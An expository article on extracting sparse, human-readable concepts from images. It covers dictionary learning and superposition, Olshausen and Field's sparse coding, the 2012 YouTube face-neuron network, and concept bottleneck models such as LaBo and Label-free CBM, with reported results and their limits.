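# Extracting sparse, readable concepts from images

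## What it means to describe an image by a few concepts

Sparse concept extraction describes an image with a short list of properties that a person can recognise, such as "dog", "snow" or "striped belly", each weighted by how strongly it appears. Researchers use these lists to find out what a vision model has detected in an image, to search large image collections, and to build classifiers whose decisions people can check. The methods draw on research on sparse codes in neuroscience and signal processing, and on attempts to understand what the internal activity of a trained neural network represents.

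### One photograph, three descriptions

The plainest description of a photograph, such as one of a dog standing in snow beside a sledge, is its pixels. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. A program can use these numbers to display, crop or brighten the photograph, but no single number is enough to identify the dog, and a small movement of the camera changes nearly all of them.

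An encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, gives a second description. This vector is called the image's embedding and typically has several hundred to a few thousand entries. Similar images, such as two photographs of dogs in snow, get embeddings that point in similar directions, so a program can search for similar pictures by comparing angles. But a person can learn almost nothing about the image by reading the embedding, because a single entry, such as −0.37 in position 412, has no obvious meaning.

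An image can be described by a short list of weighted concepts, such as dog 0.8, snow 0.6, sledge 0.3 (the weights are invented). A person can compare the list with the picture and notice a mistake. A program can use such lists to find every photograph with snow and no dog, or delete "snow" from a list and check whether a classifier still predicts "husky". Because it is short, the list in this example omits the breed of the dog, the light and the position of the sledge.

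We can partly recover where a concept appears in an image. A vision transformer, the most common kind of encoder today, cuts the image into small squares called patches and computes an embedding for each one. A list of concepts for each patch then shows, for example, where the snow is. To get a list for the whole image, Chiaburu and colleagues take the highest weight that each concept reaches on any patch, so one very snowy corner is enough to put "snow" on the list.

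In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether the embeddings of two separate images add up to the embedding of an image that combines their contents. They ran photographs of a dog, a cat and both animals together through a vision transformer, and found that the sum of the first two embeddings resembled the third. Over ten further examples, the resemblance was stronger than for a baseline built from the single images (p < 10⁻⁵). Adding the pixels gave no such advantage (p ≈ 0.88), since overlaying two photographs produces a blur. Ten examples are few, and resemblance falls short of equality, but if embeddings add up even roughly, it makes sense to try to separate an image's embedding into the concepts that compose it.

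### The dictionary and the code

Write x for an embedding. The attempt to undo the addition looks like this:

x ≈ b + Σ z_k d_k

Here b is a fixed offset, roughly the typical embedding. Each d_k is an atom, a direction of length 1 in the same space as x, and the atoms together form the dictionary. The weights z_k form the sparse code, so called because nearly all of them are zero. With a dictionary of 10,000 atoms, the code for the photograph above might have 9,997 zeros, which reduces the sum to 0.8 times the dog atom, 0.6 times the snow atom and 0.3 times the sledge atom. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this formula to decompose the activations (the internal numbers) of a small language model, and they stress that dictionary learning has used it for decades.

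Two measures say how sparse a code is. L0 is the number of nonzero weights, so the example has an L0 of 3. L1 is the sum of the weights' sizes, here 1.7. The codes (0.9, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) have the same L1, but their L0 is 1 and 3. A reader of the list cares about L0. But finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and many methods reduce L1 instead. This is also why atoms have a fixed length. Otherwise, doubling every atom and halving every weight would halve L1 without making the description any shorter. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns the atoms and the codes together and is trained to keep the codes sparse.

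One entry of a learned code is called a feature. It is a mathematical object, and nothing in the formula makes it match a human concept. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular atoms and codes with few active entries may be necessary for readable concepts but are not sufficient. Researchers blur the distinction between features and concepts, partly because they use so many terms. Klindt and colleagues list "sources", "factors of variation", "latent variables", "features" and "concepts" as names that different fields give to the same thing.

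Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare choosing the number of atoms in a dictionary to building a vocabulary. Suppose somebody sees a tree by a sidewalk from the window every morning and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves one word in the vocabulary and one in each morning's description. When a tree later appears without a sidewalk, the speaker also needs the word "nosidewalk", to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", and the saving is lost. More generally, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that if every embedding is a sparse sum of atoms, and the inputs cover the combinations of atoms richly enough, then any smaller dictionary that still describes every embedding exactly must use at least twice as many atoms for some of them.

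That theorem depends on a large assumption, and the evidence for the assumption comes from text. Among SAEs of different sizes trained on text embeddings, about 70% of the features at a size of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. The other 30% did not, so a learned vocabulary depends partly on the dictionary size chosen.

### More concepts than dimensions

If each neuron (a single unit of the vision network itself) responded to exactly one concept, we could read an image's concepts off the active neurons and wouldn't need a dictionary. Some neurons do seem to work this way, and researchers call them monosemantic. Others, called polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, though researchers disagree about how polysemantic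 such neurons really are.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) examine the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

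The smallest interesting case has three concepts in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart: dog at (1, 0), snow at (−0.5, 0.87) and sledge at (−0.5, −0.87). An image's point is the sum of the directions of the concepts it contains. To read a concept back, we take the dot product of the point with that concept's direction and set negative results to zero.

| In the image | Point | Readouts for dog, snow, sledge | After cutting off negatives |
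|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog and snow | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the readout is perfect, even though three concepts share two dimensions. When two are present, the readout identifies both correctly but gives each half its true strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the image is represented the same way as an image containing none of them.

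A better reading method can correct the middle row. Every code that leads to the point (0.5, 0.87) has the form (1+t, 1+t, t). Among those without negative weights, the one with the smallest L1 norm has t = 0, which correctly gives dog 1, snow 1 and sledge 0. No reading method can correct the last row, where all three concepts are present. Elhage and colleagues describe the triangle as giving up this combination, which is the best one to give up when the concepts are rare and equally important.

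Superposition therefore works much better for rare concepts than for common ones, because rare concepts seldom appear in the same image. If each of the three appears in 5% of images, independently of the others, then about 95% of the images that contain any of them contain just one, and fewer than one in a thousand contain all three. If each appears in half of all images, the share with just one falls to 43%, and one in seven contains all three and is lost completely.

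Networks can learn this trade-off in training. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an absent concept gets a readout of about 0.3 from an active neighbour, and the network learned a small negative offset to remove such false signals. These results come from synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

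The number of dimensions also sets a limit that no training can get round. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions it takes to store m concepts when at most k are active at once. For a solver that searches for the right sparse code, as in the repair of the middle row, a number proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. Using one fixed dot product per concept, as in the table, takes roughly k²·log m, and applying a cut-off afterwards hardly helps. In both cases, the number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts, but it grows much faster with the number active in an image. Twice as many active concepts take about twice the dimensions with a solver and about four times as many with dot products.

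A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. If two concepts lie along the diagonals of the two-dimensional space of two neurons' activations, each activates both neurons, although there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still mixed concepts.

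### What "linear" commits one to

The dictionary formula relies on the assumption that a concept is a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A network layer is mostly a linear operation, so the next layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept is a direction, and needs more steps otherwise.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "linear". Snow is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides the embeddings of snowy pictures from the others. It has a consistent direction, which is a stricter condition, if adding snow to a picture shifts the embedding the same way whatever else the picture contains. The representation is additive if the embedding of a dog in snow is the dog's vector plus the snow's. Separability is common in modern models, but it does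 not guarantee a consistent direction for editing the picture's content. A dictionary needs additivity, so a successful classifier for "snow" is weaker evidence for one than it appears.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one can't say whether the hypothesis as a whole is true. The strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions or labels, handwritten digits seem to be represented by closeness to a central point rather than by a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't. One can, however, test a claim about a particular feature at a particular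 place in a particular model, on particular data. This seems right, but much of the work on sparse codes assumes the hypothesis as a whole to justify using linear tools.

### From pixels or from activations

In a paper, learning concepts "from raw images" can mean two things. The x in the formula may be the pixels of a small piece of the image, in which case the atoms are themselves small images that anyone can look at. Or x may be the activations of an encoder that has processed the pixels. Each atom is then a direction in a space we can't see, so we can only infer its meaning indirectly, for example from the images that give it the highest weight.

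A dictionary of activations describes the picture as the encoder represents it. If the encoder has discarded the difference between snow and sand, no dictionary can recover it, and the missing concept is a finding about the encoder. Activations also reflect what the encoder learned from its training data, which may include millions of captions, so a dictionary learned without labels may still depend on human words.

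### Who reads the list

To use a feature, a person needs a name for it and usually wants example images too, because the name may be wrong. Where the feature is active within an image also matters. If the ten images with the highest weight all show a dog in snow, the images alone don't reveal whether the feature is for dogs or for snow, but a map of the active patches often does.

Another model may also use the description. A classifier that takes the code as input needs only the numbers, while the people who audit it need the names. A language model that discusses the image needs the concepts in a form it can process. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) starts from the observation that most concepts, such as "yellow" or "metallic", already have a word in the language model's vocabulary. The model uses one vector per word to choose its next word, and these vectors can serve as a ready-made dictionary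 of labeled concepts.

Lee, Canby and colleagues distinguish between concepts that can be decoded from a representation and concepts that the model uses to produce its output. Showing that the model uses a concept requires an intervention to test its causal effect. One such intervention is steering, which means changing a feature's value inside the model to see how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues ask for consistency between what activates a feature and what happens when its value is increased.

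### Three questions for any method

People sometimes choose the vocabulary by labelling images with attributes in advance. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) lists sources that take less work, including knowledge bases, the 20,000 most common English words, and lists written by a language model. In a learned dictionary, nobody picks the concepts one by one, but the training images, the number of atoms and the permitted L0 strongly influence which concepts it contains.

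When a method uses a fixed vocabulary, each concept already has a name, and the method has to find that concept in the embedding. When a method learns a dictionary instead, its features have to be named afterwards. A person can look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and think of a word, or a program can find the word whose embedding is closest to those of the images. The program can use CLIP, for example, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

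A name can fit a feature's top images and still be wrong. If those images all show snow, the feature might be named "snow", but it might equally be for white backgrounds or winter sports. Telling these apart requires images that fit one name but not the others, such as a white tablecloth or a ski jump in summer, and ideally an intervention as well. The 2023 survey reports an intervention on image-generating networks in which removing the units that represented trees left fewer trees in the output images. This is stronger evidence than a classifier that detects "tree" in the activations, since the classifier may have found a correlation that the network never uses.

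## Learning features from pixels alone: sparse coding and Google's 2012 network

In 1996, sparse coding learned edges from landscape photographs without labels. In 2012, researchers at Google and Stanford University presented a network trained on frames from YouTube videos, also without labels. A few of its units responded to faces, human bodies and cats.

### Sparse codes for patches of landscape

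Each "simple cell" in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, responds best to an edge or bar with a particular position, orientation and coarseness. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether an algorithm would learn the same patterns if it only had to describe natural images faithfully with few active atoms.

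Earlier algorithms had not produced a full set of such patterns. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the perpendicular directions along which the pixels vary most. Its components spread across the whole patch, and most don't resemble the patterns that cells in the cortex respond to. They reflect only how pairs of pixels vary together, whereas an edge involves many pixels at once. Olshausen and Field point out that noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a photograph, but no edges, produces components that look identical to the photograph's.

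Their own method minimises a cost with two parts. With x for the pixels of a patch, and the offset b left out, it is:

E = ‖x − Σ z_k d_k‖² + λ Σ S(z_k/σ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, where λ sets its weight and σ is a scaling constant. For S they tried |z| (which gives the L1 norm), log(1+z²) and −exp(−z²), and all three gave similar results. Each gives a larger penalty when activity is spread over many atoms. For instance, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but with σ = 1 the L1 penalty is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second, and the logarithmic penalties are 0.69 and 0.81.

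The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It holds the atoms fixed and finds the code for a patch. A weight rises if its atom resembles the patch, and falls if other active atoms already account for the same pixels. The sparsity cost pulls every weight towards zero. The weights settle where these influences balance.
2. It holds the codes fixed and improves the atoms. It subtracts the rebuilt patch from the real one and moves each atom slightly towards what is left over, in proportion to the atom's weight. An atom with zero weight on a patch learns nothing from it.

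During training, the algorithm adjusts the length of each atom so that all the weights vary equally, which stops the atoms from growing while the weights shrink.

Olshausen and Field first tested their method on artificial images composed of known parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. They then took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels, and filtered them so that coarse variations in brightness would not dominate the error. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the filtered photographs and used them to train 192 atoms, updating the atoms after every 100 patches. The dictionary stabilised after about 400,000 patches.

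Nearly all the atoms were small edges or bars, each with its own position, orientation and scale. On average they were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and they responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide, compared with about 1.5. The reconstruction error was 10% of the images' variance. So faithful reconstruction and sparsity together are enough to produce patterns much like those of simple cells. This doesn't show that the cortex computes a sparse code, and the model didn't explain some properties of simple cells, such as sensitivity to the direction of movement.

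A year later, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined dictionaries with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions. Each patch then has many possible codes, as in the example of three concepts in two dimensions, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used. Such dictionaries are now standard for activations.

### Why a single layer stops at edges

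A list of edges is easy to draw but nearly useless for describing what a photograph shows. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 non-overlapping patches of the size Olshausen and Field used. If, for illustration, ten atoms are active on each patch, the description has almost 2,000 entries, and none of them represents a whole object such as a dog.

Larger patches alone don't solve this. An atom showing a whole dog fits one dog in one position, at one size, in one light. If the dog moves by a few pixels, the match is poor. Edges occur in nearly every picture, so a dictionary of limited size reduces its error much more by storing edges than by storing dogs.

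Coates, Karpathy and Ng tested this in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, using 32-by-32-pixel patches from YouTube thumbnails. They used a variant of K-means clustering that amounts to a very strict sparse code, with at most one nonzero weight per patch. It learned only edges and arcs when applied directly to the pixels of the full dataset. They scored each feature as a face detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if the feature ranks every face above every non-face image. The best edge or arc scored about 45%. A smaller training set with more faces produced a few rough face templates, the best scoring 64%.

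They then added a layer. The new system learned edges from subpatches of 8 by 8 pixels, grouped similar edges together, and kept only the strongest response in each group, so that shifting an edge slightly made little difference. A second round of clustering on these responses produced 150,000 features, the best of which scored 86% on faces. A linear classifier trained on the pixels with labels scored 77%. Both rounds used the same clustering rule, so the gain came from the lower layer's tolerance of small shifts.

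### Ten million video frames

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) built a deeper and much larger system, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2012. They wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces without being told which images contain them. They took one colour frame, 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. A standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 random patches from these frames.

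The network has nine layers, made by repeating a stage of three layers three times:

- **Filtering:** Each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small region of its input, 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage. Unlike in a convolutional network, neurons at different positions do not share weights.
- **Pooling:** Each neuron combines a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filter responses by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Its output stays high whichever of the filters responds.
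- **Contrast normalisation:** The network subtracts the average activity of the surrounding neurons and divides by its strength, so that a bright region doesn't drown out a dim one.

Le and colleagues call their network a sparse autoencoder, a name that now usually refers to a small network trained on another model's activations. Theirs was a complete vision network with a billion weights, while other large networks at the time had around 10 million.

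The 2012 network's training objective resembles Olshausen and Field's from 1996. Each of its three stages rebuilds its input from its filter responses, and training minimises the total reconstruction error and sparsity penalty across the stages. The network is faster because it computes its responses in a single pass, whereas Olshausen and Field's algorithm has to search for a code for every patch. It also applies the sparsity penalty to pools of filters rather than to individual filters. If two filters in the same pool respond with strengths 3 and 4, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 (ignoring constants). If they were in separate pools, it would be 3 + 4 = 7. Training therefore favours pools whose filters respond to the same images, such as filters for slightly shifted versions of one edge, which makes the pooled output less sensitive to such shifts.

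Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Le and colleagues divided the data into five portions and trained a copy of the network on each. Each copy ran on 169 machines, and the copies exchanged updates through shared servers.

### Finding the face neuron

After training the network, Le and colleagues had to test its neurons to find out which, if any, responded to faces. They used 37,000 labelled images, of which 13,026 were faces from the dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild and the rest were random objects from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, classified an image as a face if the activation was above the threshold, and recorded the best accuracy. They then repeated the search with test sets for human bodies and cat faces.

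| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron with random, untrained weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best first-layer neuron | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as templates | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| K-means on small images | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Best neuron without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
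| Best neuron in the full network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats.)

The neuron's 81.7% accuracy is less impressive compared with the 64.8% from always answering "not a face". The neuron gets about 6,800 of the 37,000 images wrong, while that baseline gets 13,026 wrong, so the neuron removes about half of the errors. Choosing the best neuron and threshold on the test images also inflates the result. But the untrained network went through the same selection and gained only 2.2 points over the baseline, so selection explains little of the improvement.

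In the most telling control, Le and colleagues used the face detector to delete every training image in which it found a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the level of the simple templates, so the original neuron had learned from the faces in the videos. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from faces the detector missed, and some may come from the test, since its faces and distractors belong to different photo collections and could differ in framing or colour.

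Two kinds of image were evidence that the neuron detected faces. The 48 test images that activated it most strongly showed faces, as did an artificial image that Le and colleagues computed by adjusting pixels to maximise the neuron's activation. The neuron also kept responding when they shifted, enlarged and rotated faces, although each test averaged over only ten faces or sequences.

Coates and colleagues showed that learning face features didn't require as much computing power as Google used. Their two-layer system ran on 240 cores, and they estimate that far fewer than 0.1% of its training patches contained a well-framed face.

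### What the features added on ImageNet

Le and colleagues also used the network to classify ImageNet photographs. They started from weights learned without labels on YouTube and ImageNet images, added a classifier for each category, and trained the whole network with labels. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights.

| ImageNet version | Previous best | Random starting weights | Weights learned without labels |
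|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a 70% relative improvement over the previous best for 22,000 categories. That is a rise of 6.5 percentage points. The control, which had no unlabelled training, achieved 4.3 of those points, and learning without labels added the other 2.2. Learning without labels mattered more with 10,000 categories, where the network beat the previous best only when it started from the learned weights. The comparisons with earlier work are approximate because the test images were not identical. These results don't show whether the neurons are readable, because labelled training changed all the weights and the classifiers could use any combination of neurons.

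### Neurons without names

Le and colleagues found the face neuron by starting with a concept and looking for a neuron that matched it. This method needs labelled images of the concept, and it works only for concepts somebody has thought to test. They tested three concepts and named the best neuron for each, which left all the other neurons unnamed. Coates and colleagues also needed labelled faces to find good face detectors, and found only "a handful" among their 150,000 features.

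The training objective also didn't require a neuron to respond to only one concept. It rewarded reconstructing images with few active pools, and a neuron that responds to both faces and clocks can help do that. The accuracy figure doesn't rule this out, because about 6,800 errors could mean that the neuron misses half of the faces and rarely responds to other images, or that it finds 80% of the faces and also responds to more than 4,000 other images.

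Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, investigated this problem in networks trained with labels. One common measure counts how many of the 60 images that activate a neuron most strongly show the same thing. Gale and colleagues used 721,536 photographs from 1,000 categories, or about 720 per category, so a neuron's top 60 images can all be lamps even if it misses the other 660. When they counted misses and false alarms over the whole set, even the most selective neurons did badly on one or both. Le and colleagues used a different network, but the same limitation applies to their face neuron, because a row of 48 faces shows only the images that activate it most.

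### From pixels to activations

Also in 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on 1.3 million labelled photographs to distinguish 1,000 categories. It had 60 million weights, about a seventeenth as many as Le and colleagues' network, and its top five guesses included the right category for more than 80% of images. The two networks' results aren't directly comparable, because Le and colleagues' network had to choose among 22,000 categories, which is much harder. After 2012, researchers could get strong visual representations from networks trained for other purposes, so they no longer had to train a single system to produce representations that were both strong and readable.

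Activations are also preferable for a mathematical reason. The dictionary formula assumes that the parts of an image add up, and pixels violate this whenever one object stands in front of another. When a dog hides the snow behind it, the pixels there show only the dog. Klindt and colleagues' small experiment with cats and dogs suggests that embeddings come closer to adding up. A good encoder also removes much of the variation in position, size and lighting, so one direction can represent dogs in many different photographs, whereas a dictionary on pixels would need a separate atom for each.

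Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply the sparse coding formula to a network's activations instead of pixels. Like Le and colleagues' network, they compute the code directly rather than searching for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining the internals of AI models, traces modern SAEs to Olshausen and Field and to work in signal processing on representing a signal with a few elements of a large dictionary.

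After the change of input, the atoms still need names, but people can no longer name them by looking at them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls an SAE's atoms "candidate feature directions".

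## Classifying through named attributes: concept bottleneck models

Users of a learned dictionary have to name its atoms themselves, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) starts with named concepts. Its designer lists concepts that matter for a task, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak" for telling birds apart. The designer then trains a classifier that scores each concept and predicts the species from those scores. The scores are the bottleneck because the image can influence the prediction only through them. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

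### Two predictors, three ways to train them

The model has two parts. The first, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and the second, f, turns the scores into a predicted label ŷ:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

To turn an ordinary network into a CBM, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and add a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept. Every training image therefore needs concept labels as well as a final label, but the trained model can classify new images without any labels.

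Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels and g to the images, separately. When the two are joined, f receives g's predictions, with mistakes of a kind it never met in training. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to the usual mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

label error + λ × concept error

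With a small λ, the network can distort the concept scores to improve its label predictions. At λ = 0 it is an ordinary classifier, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential model.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The bird attributes were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label.

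| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

(The knee columns give root mean squared errors. An ordinary network has no concept scores, so for the last row Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the concepts off its activations.)

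On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, an error of 24.0% against the ordinary network's 17.5% means over a third more mistakes, although Koh and colleagues call these results comparable too. Only joint training closes most of the gap.

A bottleneck can also protect against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds, pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, and shuffled the scenes for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint CBM got 48.2% wrong. Many species share an attribute such as "black wings", so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training, and any one background was less useful to g for predicting it.

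### Correcting a concept

The main attraction of the design is that people can correct concept scores at test time. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray, she can change that score, and f recomputes the grade. She can also change a score to check whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the narrowed joint.

Koh and colleagues simulated such a user by replacing predicted scores with the recorded true values. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten were replaced, as expected, since its f had trained on true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when corrected, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

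Correcting bird attributes is more awkward. In the sequential and joint models, f takes unbounded raw scores, so "yes, the wings are black" doesn't correspond to any particular number. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no", and corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. The independent model improved substantially, but the joint model, which was the most accurate CBM without corrections, didn't improve. A version of the joint model that passed probabilities to f did improve with corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the original.

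These simulations make the method look better than it is. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and because of the majority vote, the "true" attributes of a bird are those of its species, so an expert who supplies enough of them has nearly given away the species.

### Letting a language model write the list

Labelling every training image with 112 attributes is expensive, and few tasks come with such labels. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, a method that doesn't need attribute labels. A language model writes the concepts, and CLIP scores how well each image matches them.

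LaBo first prompts GPT-3 to describe each class, for example with "describe what the axolotl looks like", and collects 500 sentences per class. A smaller language model splits these sentences into short phrases, and a program deletes class names from the phrases because a name such as "axolotl" would reveal the class.

LaBo then chooses 50 phrases per class, favouring phrases that are discriminative and differ from one another. To measure how discriminative a phrase is, it computes the average CLIP similarity between the phrase and the training images of each class, and rescales these averages into shares p that sum to 1. The phrase's score is Σ p log p, which is highest when one class has nearly all of the similarity. With two classes, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 score −0.33, while equal shares score −0.69. To measure diversity, LaBo takes each candidate phrase's similarity to the closest chosen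 phrase and adds up these similarities. Ten rewordings of "black wings" would give a low sum because candidates about beaks and feet would have no close match. LaBo maximises a weighted total of the two measures by adding one phrase at a time. A phrase never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set within it, which guarantees that this greedy search gets within a constant factor of the best possible total.

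Next, LaBo scores each image on each phrase by the dot product of their CLIP embeddings, so g needs no training. Finally, it fits a linear layer that gives every phrase a weight for every class. A weight starts out higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class, which helps when there are few training images.

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP embeddings. Averaged over 11 datasets, with one training image per class, LaBo was right 63.4% of the time and the direct classifier 51.7%, so the phrases are a useful substitute for data when data are scarce. With all the training images, LaBo was slightly less accurate, at 85.7% against 87.4%.

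It is less clear whether people can rely on the phrases. Yang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the five phrases with the highest weights for a sample of classes. On average, the workers thought a phrase described only 24.0% of the images of its own class, and 14.1% of the ten images that CLIP scored highest for it. When Yang and colleagues picked GPT-3's phrases at random instead, the second figure rose to 22.5%, so the selection step that raised accuracy made the scores harder to trust. They suggest that this step favours specific phrases, which CLIP has trouble recognising. Low-resolution images in two of the datasets also lowered the ratings. But some phrases couldn't have worked on any image. One of the three most important phrases for the Arctic tern concerns its breeding grounds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, and CLIP still gives every photograph a score for it.

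Like LaBo, Label-free CBM (Oikarinen et al., 2023) gets its concepts from a GPT model and filters them. But while LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly, Label-free CBM trains a layer on top of another vision network to match them, so the classifier can use an encoder that wasn't trained on captions. It then fits a final layer in which most weights are zero.

### Thousands of small contributions

Fifty phrases for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 50,000 phrases. A linear layer multiplies the score for each phrase by a weight and adds up the products. The sum may be hard to understand even though each product is easy to understand. Suppose the five largest contributions to "husky" add up to 0.5, and 4,500 others contribute 0.001 each. An explanation that lists only the top five would look sensible but leave out contributions that add up to nine times as much.

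Label-free CBM deals with this by limiting the weights, so each class depends on a fixed, fairly small set of concepts. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, object that images of the same class differ, and that the set should depend on the image. They compute a CLIP similarity s for each concept, as LaBo does, and put a switch z in front of it that is either 0 or 1:

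score for a class = Σ z_m s_m w_m

Here w_m is the weight of concept m for that class. A second linear layer computes the probability that each switch is on from the image's embedding, and the model samples the switch from a Bernoulli distribution with that probability. Because a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 provides no useful gradient, Panousis and colleagues use a smooth approximation during training. They also penalise the model for departing from a prior under which each switch is on with probability 0.0001, which discourages it from using concepts that don't improve the classification.

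On ImageNet, the model used on average about 7% of its 4,505 concepts per image and reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 77.9% when it used all of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, it used about two of 128 concepts per image. On Places365, a set of scenes, accuracy fell by almost two percentage points.

The switches may partly explain why the model does better with less information, which is surprising. Each switch takes the whole embedding as input and is trained only on the class labels, so the switch for "striped" need not be on when there are stripes. The pattern of switches can therefore give the final layer information about the image that no concept score contains. Even 7% of the concepts can be a long list. In one ImageNet example, 217 concepts were on, and Panousis and colleagues show only the few that contributed most to the decision.

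### Random words

Readable names are of little use if the classifier would work as well with other names. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Roth and colleagues tested this for a method that uses CLIP, without further training, to compare an image with several descriptions of each class. The descriptions are written by a language model, such as "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud" for a tornado. Roth and colleagues replaced them with random words and characters, and accuracy was about the same. However, the method is not a CBM, and the class name stays in every prompt, where it can account for most of the accuracy.

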